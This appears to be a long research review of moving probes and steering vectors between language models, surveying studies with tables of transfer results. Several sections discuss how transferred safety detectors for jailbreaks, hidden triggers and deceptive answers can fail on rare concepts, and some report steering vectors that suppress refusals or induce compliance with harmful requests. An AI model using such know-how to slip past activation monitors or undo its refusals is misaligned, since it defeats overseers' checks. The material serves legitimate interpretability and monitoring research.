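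Measuring w1·r directly on held-out texts is easy and requires no labels. It also gives an upper bound on how many decisions can change. By Chebyshev's inequality, the share of texts whose score moves by *m* or more is at most the average squared difference divided by m². If the typical (root-mean-square) difference is 0.1, at most 4% of scores can move by 0.5 or more. This bound applies only to texts like those in the held-out set. Because it is based on an average, it can also miss failures on rare concepts. If only one text in a thousand contains the concept, the moved probe could fail on all such texts and the average would barely change.

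Average prediction error is also misleading for steering vectors, but in a different way. With ordinary least squares, the variance of each coordinate of the moved vector is σ² v1ᵀ (H1 H1ᵀ)⁻¹ v1. If v1 lies along a principal direction in which the source activations have variance *q*, this is about σ² |v1|² / (nq). A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore needs a hundred times as many texts for the same accuracy. Errors along a low-variance direction barely affect predictions on ordinary text, because the activations vary little along it, but they do affect steering, which pushes the activation in that direction.

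### Getting the map from the unembeddings

If two models have the same vocabulary, their unembedding tables contain tens of thousands of matched pairs of vectors, one pair per token. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) used 100,000 randomly chosen tokens to fit a linear map *A* from one model's unembeddings to the other's by least squares. This requires no text or activations.

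However, *A* estimates M⁻ᵀ rather than *M*, the map between the activations, because unembedding differences transform by M⁻ᵀ in the exact theorem. The regression should use unembeddings with their average subtracted. At the final layer, M⁻ᵀ is the correct matrix for transferring probes but not steering vectors. Lee and colleagues nevertheless apply *A* directly to steering vectors, which is correct only if *M* is orthogonal, or orthogonal up to a uniform scaling if the vector's length doesn't matter.

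The toy models with the tokens "cat", "dog" and "car" show the difference. Their *M* has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so M⁻ᵀ has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Multiplying the steering vector (−1, 1) by *M* correctly gives (0, 1), and "dog" then has a probability of 73% in model 2, as in model 1. Multiplying by M⁻ᵀ instead gives (−1, 2), which raises the probability of "dog" to 98%.

The fix is to fit the unembeddings in the opposite direction, from model 2 to model 1, and transpose the result. In the exact case, g1 differences equal Mᵀ times g2 differences, so transposing the fitted map gives *M*. This also works approximately when the models have different widths and *A* therefore has no inverse.

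Lee and colleagues still steered Llama 3 and GPT-2 models successfully with their version. This may have worked because the cosines between tokens were very similar across model sizes in these two families, which suggests that the true map is close to a rotation with uniform scaling. The cosines matched much less well across the Gemma 2 models, so the shortcut is riskier there. The unembeddings also contain noise, because some tokens hardly ever occur in training and may keep nearly random vectors. The unembedding table belongs to the final layer, so using the map at a middle layer, as Lee and colleagues did, assumes that the same alignment holds there.

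### Reading one model's activations through another's output layer

Gorbett and Jana also tested maps with a task that depends on the whole output distribution. They mapped one model's final embeddings into another model's space and used the second model's unembeddings to choose the next token. With Qwen2.5-7B's activations and Llama-3-8B's output layer, the combination answered 68 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. Qwen alone answered 70 and Llama alone 58, so the combination performed like Qwen, which supplied the activations. With Llama's activations and Qwen's output layer, the combination answered 48 correctly.

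Open-ended writing was harder. The best pairs scored about 4 to 4.7 out of 10 with AI judges, while the larger models scored roughly 6.5 to 7 on their own. Across 23 pairs of larger models, quality correlated at 0.90 with how often the two models split text into the same tokens. The theorem's requirement of a shared vocabulary could explain this, but mismatched tokens also make the paired data noisier, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

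When Gorbett and Jana repeated the test with maps between middle layers, accuracy fell to zero, and they concluded that models are linearly compatible only in the last one or two layers. The test cannot support this conclusion because it sends the mapped middle-layer activations straight to the output layer, skipping the layers in between. There is little reason to expect even the target's own middle-layer activations to produce accurate predictions that way. The paper also reports that the middle-layer maps fitted their training data to within about 10⁻¹². With 1.55 million pairs and about 4,000 coefficients per coordinate, that would require an almost exactly linear relation, so the figure more likely measures how precisely the computer solved the equations. Chen and colleagues instead passed mapped activations through the target's remaining layers, and the next-token loss rose by 8–39%.

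## Inputs and activations outside the shared data

An alignment map is fitted on one set of texts, but the tools it transfers are used on others. The map can fail on new texts because the two models make different predictions for them, or because the activations it was fitted on never varied along some direction. Steering adds another problem, since it can push an activation to a point that no input produces.

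### When the models disagree about an input

At the final layer, the map's error on a new input depends only on how the two models' outputs differ. Take the matrices L1 and L2 from the theorem's proof, whose columns are unembedding differences for *d* token pairs. On any input *x*, L1ᵀ f1(x) lists model 1's log-odds for those pairs, and L2ᵀ f2(x) lists model 2's. Let δ(x) be the difference between the lists:

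δ(x) = L2ᵀ f2(x) − L1ᵀ f1(x).

Since M = L2⁻ᵀ L1ᵀ, multiplying both sides by L2⁻ᵀ gives

f2(x) − M f1(x) = L2⁻ᵀ δ(x).

The error of a moved probe follows. The columns of L1 span the space, so any probe is a weighted sum of them, w1 = L1 a. The probe rule turns this into w2 = L2 a, with the same weights. In other words, a final-layer probe computes a weighted sum of the model's own log-odds, and the moved probe applies the same weights to the other model's log-odds. The two scores therefore differ by

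w2·f2(x) − w1·f1(x) = a·δ(x).

In the toy models with the tokens "cat", "dog" and "car", suppose a new input has the embedding (1, 0) in model 1 and (1, 1) in model 2. Model 1 gives "cat" 67% and "dog" 24%, and model 2 reverses these probabilities. The log-odds of "cat" and "dog" against "car" are (2, 1) in model 1 and (1, 2) in model 2, so the change is δ = (−1, 1). The formula gives an error of (0, 1), which is the gap between model 2's embedding, (1, 1), and M f1 = (1, 0). The probe (1, −1) has the weights a = (1, −1) and scores +1 in model 1. The moved probe, (1, −2), scores −1 in model 2, a change of a·δ = −2.

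Small differences between models can add up over thousands of token pairs. If a probe has 4,096 weights of size 0.01 and the models' log-odds differ by 0.1 on every pair, the score changes by about 0.06 when the signs of the differences are random, but by 4.1 when the differences all change the score in the same direction.

Anyone who can see both models' log-probabilities can compute δ(x) without labels or activations. But this requires running the source model on the input, which transferring a detector is supposed to make unnecessary. The check therefore suits occasional audits better than live monitoring. For real models, *M* also depends somewhat on the choice of token pairs, and fitting a map to activations adds estimation error. No such formula exists for a middle layer, because equal outputs don't guarantee matching activations there.

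The theorem's restriction to the shared data applies to replies as well as inputs, because Roeder and colleagues state the equality of log-odds only for tokens that can follow the input in the data. Marconato and colleagues instead assume that the models give equal outputs on every finite sequence of tokens. The guarantee then covers every input, but nobody can check that assumption.

### Directions that the fitting text never varied

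A fitted map can fail even when the two models agree on everything. Suppose model 1's activations are h1 = (p, q, s). In ordinary text, *p* and *q* vary and *s* is always 0, but in text with the concept of interest, *s* is 1. Model 2's activations are the same numbers in a different order and scale, h2 = (q, p, 2s).

Moving a probe requires the reverse map *N*, which predicts h1 from h2. If we fit *N* on ordinary text, where the third coordinate of h2 is always zero, ridge regression sets the third column of *N* to zero. With a small penalty, the fitted matrix is very close to the one on the left, while the correct matrix is on the right.

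| Row of *N* | Fitted on ordinary text | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| predicts *p* | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| predicts *q* | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| predicts *s* | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5) |

The fit has an R² of 1 on held-out ordinary text. But the probe for the concept, w1 = (0, 0, 1), becomes Nᵀ w1 = (0, 0, 0). The transferred probe gives every text the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, although model 2 represents the concept perfectly. Comparing the two probes' scores on held-out ordinary text doesn't reveal the problem either, because both scores are constant there. A steering vector along *s* also maps to zero.

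Ordinary least squares has no unique solution in this case, because any numbers in the third column fit equally well. With slight noise, it returns essentially random numbers in that column. Suppose noise makes the third coordinate of h2 vary by 0.001, and the part of *s* that h2 cannot predict has a standard deviation of 0.1. With 10,000 texts, the fitted entry then has a standard error of 1, twice the correct value of 0.5.

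One warning sign requires only the target model and some unlabelled texts. For a new activation *h*, measured from the mean of the fitting data, estimation error adds a variance of

σ² · hᵀ (H2 H2ᵀ)⁻¹ h

to a least-squares prediction. Statisticians call the factor after σ² the leverage. On texts like the fitting texts it averages about d/n, so a text with a hundred times that leverage lies largely along directions that the data barely determined. Low leverage is less informative, since the models may still disagree about the text.

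### Steering to activations that no input produces

Suppose a middle layer in each model computes the same single number *h*, which lies between −3 and 3 on every possible input. Model 1's upper layers pass *h* on unchanged. Model 2's upper layers compute *h* − 5·max(0, *h* − 3), where the second term is zero on every input. The two models have identical outputs, the map between them is exact, and every probe transfers perfectly.

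Although the two models give the same output on every input, the same steering vector can affect them in opposite ways. Adding 2 to an activation of 2 raises Model 1's output from 2 to 4. In Model 2, the same change switches on the dormant term, so the output falls from 2 to −1.

This is why theory guarantees less for steering than for probing at a middle layer, where transferring a probe requires only that the map between the models holds. The difference is smaller for small steering vectors, because if the activations of real inputs densely fill a region, models with equal outputs must respond alike to small steps within it.

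Some experiments push activations far from their average. Bonás and colleagues used transferred vectors at strengths of one to eight times the typical spread of activations on harmless requests. If those activations followed a bell curve, a push of four times the spread from the average would reach a value that only about one harmless request in 30,000 exceeds. Harmful requests may lie further out, so some real inputs may reach that point, but it is well beyond most of the data used to fit the map.

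Steering can also fail this way within a single model. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) found a direction that separates lies from honest answers. Adding it during eight honest answers produced incoherent text rather than coherent lies, and subtracting it during eight deceptive answers never restored the truth. Steering may have moved the activations outside the range in which the model works normally, or the direction may correlate with lying without causing it.

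### Why safety detectors are especially exposed

Safety detectors look for things that are rare in ordinary text, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), hidden triggers (phrases that switch on a planted behaviour) and deceptive answers. If one text in 100,000 is a jailbreak, a random sample of 12,800 texts has an 88% chance of containing none.

A few examples of a concept in the shared data don't improve the fit much. Suppose a concept occurs in one text in 10,000 and shifts the activation by ten times the usual spread, along a direction in which activations don't otherwise vary. The variance along that direction is then 10²/10,000, or 1%, of the usual variance, so the fit needs about a hundred times as many texts to be as accurate there as in a typical direction.

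Adding unlabelled examples to the fitting data helps with known jailbreaks but not with hidden triggers, because the person who planted a trigger may be the only one who knows it. If only one of the two models has the trigger, their outputs also differ on inputs that contain it, so a map that is correct on all other text may not hold on those inputs.

Deceptive answers are also difficult to study with paired data. Both models process the same text, but when model 1 processes a lie that model 2 wrote, model 1 is not itself lying, so the internal state that accompanies the lie may be present only in model 2's activations. Instructing both models to lie avoids this problem, but instructed lies may differ from spontaneous ones.

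Formatting can also cause a mismatch. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps on general web text, excluding all special tokens, and they note that they did not test chat-formatted text. A detector for a chatbot often uses the activation at the last token of the formatted prompt, which may be one of the special tokens that separate the user's turn from the model's.

### Whether rare concepts use common directions

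The example with a constant coordinate is a worst case. A model may represent a rare concept mostly with directions along which its activations also vary on ordinary text. For instance, a request for help with poisoning someone shares its subject and vocabulary with crime reports and detective novels, so a map fitted on those texts could carry over much of the information a detector uses.

The earlier example, h1 = (p, q, s), illustrates how much of a probe might survive transfer. Here *p* now stands for violent subject matter and has a standard deviation of 1 around its mean. Harmful requests raise the mean of *p* by 1 and set *s* to 1, and the probe is w1 = (1, 0, 1). The map fitted on ordinary text keeps the probe's dependence on *p* but loses its dependence on *s*. The table assumes that scores are normally distributed.

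| Harmful requests compared with | AUROC of the original probe | AUROC of the moved probe |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary text (mean of *p* is 0, *s* = 0) | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| crime reports (mean of *p* is 1, *s* = 0) | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The transferred probe is still of some use for telling harmful requests from ordinary text, but it cannot distinguish a harmful request from a crime report. The part of a probe that survives the transfer is, by construction, one along which harmless text also varies. Tests of a transferred probe should therefore include harmless texts that resemble the harmful ones.

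Experiments by Bonás and colleagues allow a rough check of the reply on real models. The 256 directions that each of their maps kept from harmless requests contained 24%, 42% and 59% of the squared length of the three harm directions. For a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, the average would be only 6%. The harm directions therefore overlapped with ordinary variation far more than random directions would, but two of the three still lost more than half of their squared length.

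The transferred directions still changed behaviour. When Bonás and colleagues used steering to suppress harmful calls, the rate of such calls fell from 48% to 13% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 and from 19% to 11% in Ministral-3-14B, with hardly any loss on legitimate tasks. Qwen3.5-27B made too few harmful calls to test suppression.

This supports the reply, but the evidence has limits. The harmless fitting requests had the same general form as the harmful ones, so the text changed less than it would from Wikipedia to jailbreaks. The reduction in Llama ranged from 12 to 39 points, depending on which language model judged the calls. When the researchers reversed the push in Llama, a control direction built from shuffled labels changed the rate by 47 points, compared with 28 for the moved direction, while random directions had almost no effect. Part of what the map carried over may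 therefore have little to do with harm specifically.

### Maps tested on new kinds of text

Other experiments show larger failures. When Chen and colleagues transferred probes from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one, the probes worked reasonably well on most of eight datasets but poorly on those about code and about languages. Retraining the probes on the same transferred features restored their accuracy, so the map had kept the necessary information and only the old probe weights no longer fit those features. This failure is milder than a missing direction, but repairing it requires labels.

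Their test of steering between languages is the clearest case. The table shows how often Gemma-2-2B replied in the intended language when steered with its own vector and when steered with one transferred from Gemma-2-9B.

| Language | Own vector | Moved vector |
|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% |
| French | 83% | 77% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% |
| Polish | 62% | 18% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% |
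| Latvian | 50% | 0% |

The moved vectors tended to work better for languages that were more common in the web text used to fit the map. The smaller model can write Hungarian, since its own vector makes it do so 72% of the time. Either a poorly determined direction or a real difference between the models would explain the pattern, since the models may represent a language less similarly if both were trained on little of it. Fitting a new map on Hungarian text would help separate the two explanations.

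Chen and colleagues also found that, in GPT-2, features that respond to a sentence's structure transferred fairly consistently, while features that respond to its meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. A good average over many features is therefore weak evidence of how well the one a detector needs will transfer.

When Gorbett and Jana added 128 texts from the task to the public text used to fit their maps, the first 64 supplied more than four fifths of the improvement on all four tasks. Because 64 texts can determine only a few directions, the public text had probably left a small number of important directions poorly determined. This is encouraging for known risks, where someone can collect a few dozen unlabelled examples.

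Sudakov and colleagues used their maps, fitted on general instructions, to transfer probes that detect wrong answers to trivia questions. Their own method reached an AUROC of 0.66–0.69. They don't report how the probes scored on their original models in the same comparison, so it is unclear how much performance was lost in the transfer. Among their baselines, success on held-out instructions was a poor guide to success on the trivia task. The separate linear regressions had found the correct counterpart of a held-out instruction 54–63% of the time, but their probes scored only 0.59–0.61. A map based on optimal transport, which matches features by their overall patterns of activity, found the counterpart only 3–4% of the time, yet its probes scored 0.64–0.65.

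The most optimistic result is Nyoma's, on detecting deception across model families. Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the same model's activations on 48 neutral prompts, which makes different models comparable without fitting a linear map. A probe trained on lies in one model family detected lies in two others with a mean AUROC of 0.93, or 0.82 when the lies were also elicited in a different way. But the samples were small, and performance collapsed for one pair of models after controlling for prompt length. In a related test within one model, all the lies came from the same role-play template and the honest answers from short direct questions, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template, as Nyoma acknowledges.

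## Experiments on moving probes and steering vectors between separately trained models

Sadeghi and Becker transferred both probes and steering vectors between the same three models, using a separate transfer rule for each tool, and found that probes usually kept more of their performance than steering vectors did. Most other transfer experiments test only one of the two tools, or test them on different pairs of models, so they don't show which transfers better.

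### Both tools on the same three models

Sadeghi and Becker used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, which come from different developers and use different tokenizers. They took the activation at the last token of each text, from layer 14 of 32 in Llama and Qwen and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. They fitted the maps on Wikipedia sentences unrelated to the concepts they tested.

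For truthfulness, the probe separated true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and steering was scored by how much it raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, the probe separated positive from negative Yelp reviews, and steering had to make words like "great" more likely than words like "terrible" after the phrase "Overall, the experience was". For a third concept, "unknown", the probe was given a factual question and predicted whether the model would fail to answer it correctly in six attempts. Steering towards "unknown" had to make the model say it did not know when it would otherwise give a low-confidence wrong answer.

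A steering vector has a larger effect when applied more strongly, so Sadeghi and Becker compared vectors at strengths that had the same side effect: each changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same small KL divergence.

The table gives each transferred tool's performance as a share of the performance of the target model's own tool. Performance means above-chance AUROC for probes and the size of the steering effect for steering vectors.

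| Source → target | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering | "Unknown": probe | "Unknown": steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% | 92% | 40% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% | 92% | 57% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% | 89% | 30% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% | 91% | 40% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% | 95% | 32% |
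| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% | 96% | 79% |

In the twelve cases for truthfulness and sentiment, probes kept 81–91% and steering vectors kept 44–93%. The steering vector kept less than the probe in eleven of those twelve cases and in all six cases for "unknown".

Sadeghi and Becker set thresholds in advance for truthfulness and sentiment, counting 80% or more as strong transfer and less than 50% as weak. By these criteria, only truthfulness from Llama to Gemma combined strong transfer of the probe with weak transfer of the steering vector. Both transferred strongly in two cases, sentiment from Llama to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen. The other nine cases were inconclusive because the steering vector's transfer was between 50% and 80%. Sadeghi and Becker set no such test for "unknown", but by the same thresholds, four of its six cases would show strong transfer of the probe and weak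 transfer of the steering vector. Each model is involved in two thirds of the cases, so a peculiarity of one model can influence most of the results.

The comparison favours probes, because AUROC can't exceed 1. Suppose the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, and let d′ be the distance between their averages in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.97, typical of the target's own probes here, corresponds to a d′ of 2.66. A transferred probe that loses a third of this separation still has an AUROC of about 0.895, which is 84% of the original's lead over chance. The transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept only 65–79% of d′, and by this measure they beat steering in nine of twelve cases instead of eleven. All three exceptions were for sentiment. For "unknown", where the AUROC of the target's probes was further below 1, transferred probes kept 82–92% of d′ and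 beat steering every time.

Sadeghi and Becker also tested each transfer rule on the kind of vector it wasn't meant for. Truthfulness and sentiment probes moved by the steering rule kept 62–87% of their above-chance AUROC in Llama and Qwen, but between −10% and 17% in Gemma. A vector moved by the steering rule tends to resemble the target's own difference of means. In Gemma, that difference steers well but is nearly useless as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. Moving a steering vector by the probe rule reduced its effect in all twelve cases. Vectors from Gemma then had almost no effect, between −13% and 7% of the effect of the target's own vector.

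Rotations did clearly worse than ridge maps on only two probes, the sentiment probes moved into Gemma. These kept 57% and 76% with rotations, compared with 86% and 91% with ridge maps. Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with the rotations, so their experiment doesn't show whether steering vectors need the extra stretching that ridge maps allow more than probes do.

### Other experiments with probes

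Bakker and Louizos transferred probes between models without fitting a map. They ran the same 300 or 600 "anchor" texts through each model and described every new text by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors, using the activations of all layers at once. The descriptions have the same length in every model, so a probe trained on one model's angles can be applied to another's. Because a general linear map changes these angles, the method assumes more similarity between models than the identifiability theorem guarantees.

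Six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families read multiple-choice questions, and the probes predicted the correct option. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC that such probes had on their own model, but results varied widely between tests. With two options per question, AUROC fell only from 0.962 to 0.959 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, but from 0.891 to 0.725 on TruthfulQA, which left 58% of the above-chance AUROC. The information was still present in the target models, since their own probes could predict the correct option.

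Bakker and Louizos also tested probes for unsafe replies. A separate safety model labelled the replies that each monitored model had written, so the labels described that model's own behaviour. For each target, they picked the source whose probe transferred best among the other models, which requires no labels from the target. On the BeaverTails prompts, the transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.949 for the target's own anchored probe. On Toxic-chat, the transferred probe had 0.836, compared with 0.875.

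Chen and colleagues transferred probes between two small models from the same family, from layer 3 of Pythia-70m to layer 4 of Pythia-160m. They mapped the larger model's activations into the smaller model's space and applied the smaller model's probes there. Averaged over eight classification tasks, transferred probes that used the full activations were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. Transferred probes that used only a few sparse autoencoder features lost more accuracy.

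### Steering within one model family

For steering, Chen and colleagues linked layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B with layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B. They computed a vector for each language from 100 pairs of translated sentences from the European Parliament and tested it on 163 prompts that didn't mention a language. The transferred vectors usually had either nearly the full effect of the target model's own vector or almost none, so the average effect across languages is close to the effect for hardly any of them. Results were weaker for vectors meant to make the model follow formatting instructions.

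Some finer-grained features kept their function after a move from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Chen and colleagues found two features in the smaller model whose vectors are large and lie in directions that the output layer barely reads, and which other researchers had linked to the model's confidence. The features kept both properties after the move. Another feature increased attention to the first token in a later part of both models, but reduced it elsewhere in the larger one.

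Training a sparse autoencoder from a transferred one takes 30–50% less computation, even counting the computation used to fit the map. For small autoencoders, though, fitting the map takes more computation than it saves.

Bello and colleagues also worked with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and proposed that affine maps relate the activations of any two models that share a tokenizer and training data. In their main test, they computed a vector from 128 ordinary instructions and 128 harmful requests, and used it to stop the models from refusing harmful requests. They used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the replies were harmless. Transferred vectors worked about as well as the target model's own in both directions, but with only 15 replies at each steering strength, even a difference of 30 percentage points could be due to chance.

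They then steered Gemma-2-9B on multiple-choice questions about its own preferences, once with its own vectors and once with vectors from the smaller model. The resulting scores correlated highly across questions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same model answering the same questions would give correlated scores even if neither vector had much effect. The low average squared difference between the scores is more informative.

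The paper's formula adds the map's offset to the steering vector, so that v2 = M v1 + c, but the paper doesn't explain why. By the steering rule, the offset should cancel. If M v1 is (1, 0) and c is (0, 3), the formula gives (1, 3), and after rescaling to length one, the component in the intended direction is only 0.32. The vector for the opposite behaviour would become (−1, 3), which has a cosine of 0.8 with (1, 3), so two vectors meant to have opposite effects would push the model in similar directions. Since the transferred vectors worked, either the offset was small compared with M v1 or the code left it out.

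Bello and colleagues also looked for a linear relation between the dictionaries of two sparse autoencoders, one for each Gemma model. They fitted a linear map from each of the 16,384 vectors in one dictionary to the vector with the same index in the other, which left an error with a total length of 114. This error is large, even though it is spread over 38 million entries, if each dictionary vector has length one, as is usual for such autoencoders. The total length to be explained is then only √16,384 = 128. Each vector in the first dictionary has 3,584 coordinates, and a regression on that many unrelated random numbers would leave an error of about 113. The result is therefore what one would expect if the two dictionaries were numbered independently, which is likely for separately trained autoencoders. It isn't evidence for or against a linear relation between the activations.

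### Steering across model families

Bello and colleagues compare their work with a study by Oozeer and colleagues (2025), who mostly used nonlinear networks to move steering vectors and trained those networks on the same data that defined the vectors. Oozeer and colleagues got mixed or negative results with affine maps.

Linear maps did better in a large experiment across model families, reported in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026). Its vectors come from the model's own computations instead of from contrasting texts. To find them, one calculates how a small change in a layer's activation changes the final-layer activations, and averages the result over many contexts. Combining this average with a token's unembedding gives the direction in which a small push most increases the model's tendency to produce that token. Murphy and Brostow call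 this direction the token's J-lens vector.

Researchers used 17 models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters from five families, which gave 56 ordered pairs of models from different families. For each pair, they fitted a rotation that aligned the two models' J-lens vectors for 6,000 words, then steered the target model with the rotated vectors of 300 other words. The fit matches vectors by word, so it doesn't need activations from matching texts.

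A vector that promotes "dog" should also promote "puppy" more than "carburetor". For each word, Murphy and Brostow therefore compared the rotated vector's effects on 2,499 other words with those of the target model's own vector.

| Map | Rank correlation, middle layer | Rank correlation, late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs | 0 or below | 0 or below |

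A linear map between the unembeddings alone reached 0.68 at both depths, so the intermediate layers contributed something beyond the unembeddings. Lee and colleagues used this kind of map to steer the Llama 3 and GPT-2 models. In earlier layers, at 20–33% of the models' depth, the unembedding map reached only 0.44–0.48, while maps fitted on J-lens vectors reached 0.85–0.86.

A J-lens vector is a probe by construction, since its dot product with a small push predicts how much the push promotes the token. If two equivalent models were related by a general linear map, adding such vectors to their activations would therefore not have equivalent effects. The experiment works as well as it does because the models are close to being rotations of one another. Murphy and Brostow suggest part of the reason. Many language models rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to a layer,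 and the only invertible linear changes of coordinates compatible with this step are rotations with uniform stretching. That fixes the angles within each model, but it doesn't explain why two separately trained models have similar angles. The main thing the rotation lacks compared with ridge regression is a separate rescaling of each axis. A map that whitened both models' activations, rotated between them and undid the target's whitening reached 0.84 and 0.77.

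The method also works from text to images. Murphy and Brostow took the vector for "elephant" minus "dog" from a language model, rotated it into the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL-2B, and added it to one half of a picture of two dogs. Across tests with various pairs of objects, the model reported the new object in that half alone 92% of the time, compared with 100% for the target's own vectors. Between language models and image classifiers trained without text, the rotated vectors had only 20–23% of the effect of the target's own.

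*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used rotations to move whole activations between models that had each learned a single language. It replaced part of a French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese model's activations with rotated ones from an English model, then checked whether the answer changed to match the new content, for instance to the capital of another country. This worked in 66–85% of cases, compared with 76–98% when the replacement came from the target model itself. The rotations were computed from whole sentences, not from the facts in the test.

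Sudakov and colleagues found a large gap between model families when they used a steering vector from Llama-3.2-1B to try to make four other models comply with harmful requests. They applied it at the strength that suited each target's own vector. Their proposed method produced compliance rates of 89% in Llama-3.2-3B and 84% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 20% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 29% in Qwen2.5-3B. A simpler method that matched layers by relative depth reached 52% in Qwen2.5-1.5B but failed almost completely in the other three targets. The gap is therefore at least partly due to the choice of transfer method.

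### What the map was fitted on

The largest comparison so far suggests that the data used to fit the map between two models matter more than the models' families. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) moved tools between all 110 ordered pairs of eleven instruction-tuned models, which came from five families and ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen2.5-72B. The maps were ridge regressions on last-token activations, mostly from the middle layer for refusal and from three quarters of the way up for the other tools.

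They moved a refusal vector, which makes a model refuse even harmless requests, and two tools that only read activations: one picks the correct answer from several candidates, and the other classifies film reviews as positive or negative. For the refusal vector and the answer-picking tool, the table shows the share of the effect or accuracy gain from the target's own tool that the transferred one recovered. For the sentiment probe, it shows accuracy, where chance is 50% and the targets' own probes averaged 89.5%.

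| Data used to fit the map | Refusal steering | Choosing answers, ARC | Choosing answers, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| the same plus unlabelled prompts from the task | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| the same plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| school mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

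For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts was enough to reach 102%. The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC, a science test, but these helped little with the tool for choosing answers. They were on the right topic but in the wrong format, because the tool takes a question followed by a candidate answer and the fitting data contained no answers.

When the fitting data included task prompts, refusal vectors transferred equally well within and across families. The vector from Llama-3.2-1B had 101% of the native effect in Llama-3.1-70B, and the reverse transfer reached 96%. Every target averaged at least 97%, including Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the method of Sudakov and colleagues had done poorly. One group induced refusals and the other suppressed them, but a general barrier between the Llama and Qwen families still seems unlikely. Maps fitted on the task prompts alone did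 as well (101%), so linearity was probably not the main obstacle in the study by Oozeer and colleagues either.

These results partly follow from the method. The tools are all differences of means, and Armstrong and colleagues moved each one by mapping the source activations that define it. If the map sends harmful and harmless prompts close to where the target places them, then because it is linear, it must also send the source's difference of means close to the target's. This would happen with any two models that separate harmful from harmless prompts, even if they use the distinction differently. The 88% for prompts from other datasets is better evidence, because the map had to generalize to datasets it was not fitted on.

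The practical benefit of transfer calls for the same caution, because anyone with the harmful and harmless prompts can compute the refusal vector directly in the target model, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. Transfer is more useful for the other tools, which outperformed anything the researchers could build from the target's unlabelled activations.

Removing a direction, instead of adding one, requires a good match at every layer. Armstrong and colleagues removed the transferred refusal vector from all layers of the target. This had 71% of the effect of removing the target's own vector with the ordinary map, and 82% with task prompts. When they fitted a separate map at every layer and removed that layer's own transferred vector, the effect was 101% of that from removing the target's own vectors in the same way.

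They also propose a score that predicts transfer without labels from the target model. The score is the share of a vector's length that remains after ridge regression shrinks the parts that the fitting data cover poorly. For example, if the data cover the first direction of the vector (0.6, 0.8) fully, but the second so poorly that ridge regression shrinks it to a tenth, the vector becomes (0.6, 0.08) and the score is about 0.61. Across more than 16,000 runs, tools with higher scores generally recovered more of the native effect. But the score depends only on the source model's activations, so it can detect directions that the fitting data miss but not directions that the two models represent differently.

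### Yardsticks and controls

The main experiments differ in whether the models belonged to one family and in how they ruled out other explanations.

| Study | Models | Compared with the target's own tool | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker | different families | yes | wrong transfer rule; rotation, for probes; random vector, for "unknown" |
| Bakker and Louizos | within and across families | yes | ordinary probe on the same model |
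| Chen and colleagues | same family | yes | random features, for probes; no steering |
| Bello and colleagues | same family | yes | no steering |
| Murphy and Brostow | different families | yes | random vector; shuffled word pairs |
| Armstrong and colleagues | within and across families | yes | random vectors, some of them moved through the map |

Comparing a transferred vector only with no steering can be misleading, because adding almost any large vector changes a model's behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues describe a study by Syed (2026), who used ridge regression to transfer a vector for misaligned behaviour across four model families. The vector changed the target models' behaviour, but random vectors changed it about as much. In Armstrong and colleagues' own experiments on inducing refusals, random vectors had at most 1% of the effect of the target model's own vector.

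Comparing a transferred vector with the target model's own vector is not very informative if the target's own vector barely works. Agarwal (2026) moved concept vectors between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the transferred vectors had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for the target's own vectors, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The baseline was 65.7%, so the target's own vectors added only 2.3 points. Win rates also measure only whether a vector has an effect, not how large the effect is.

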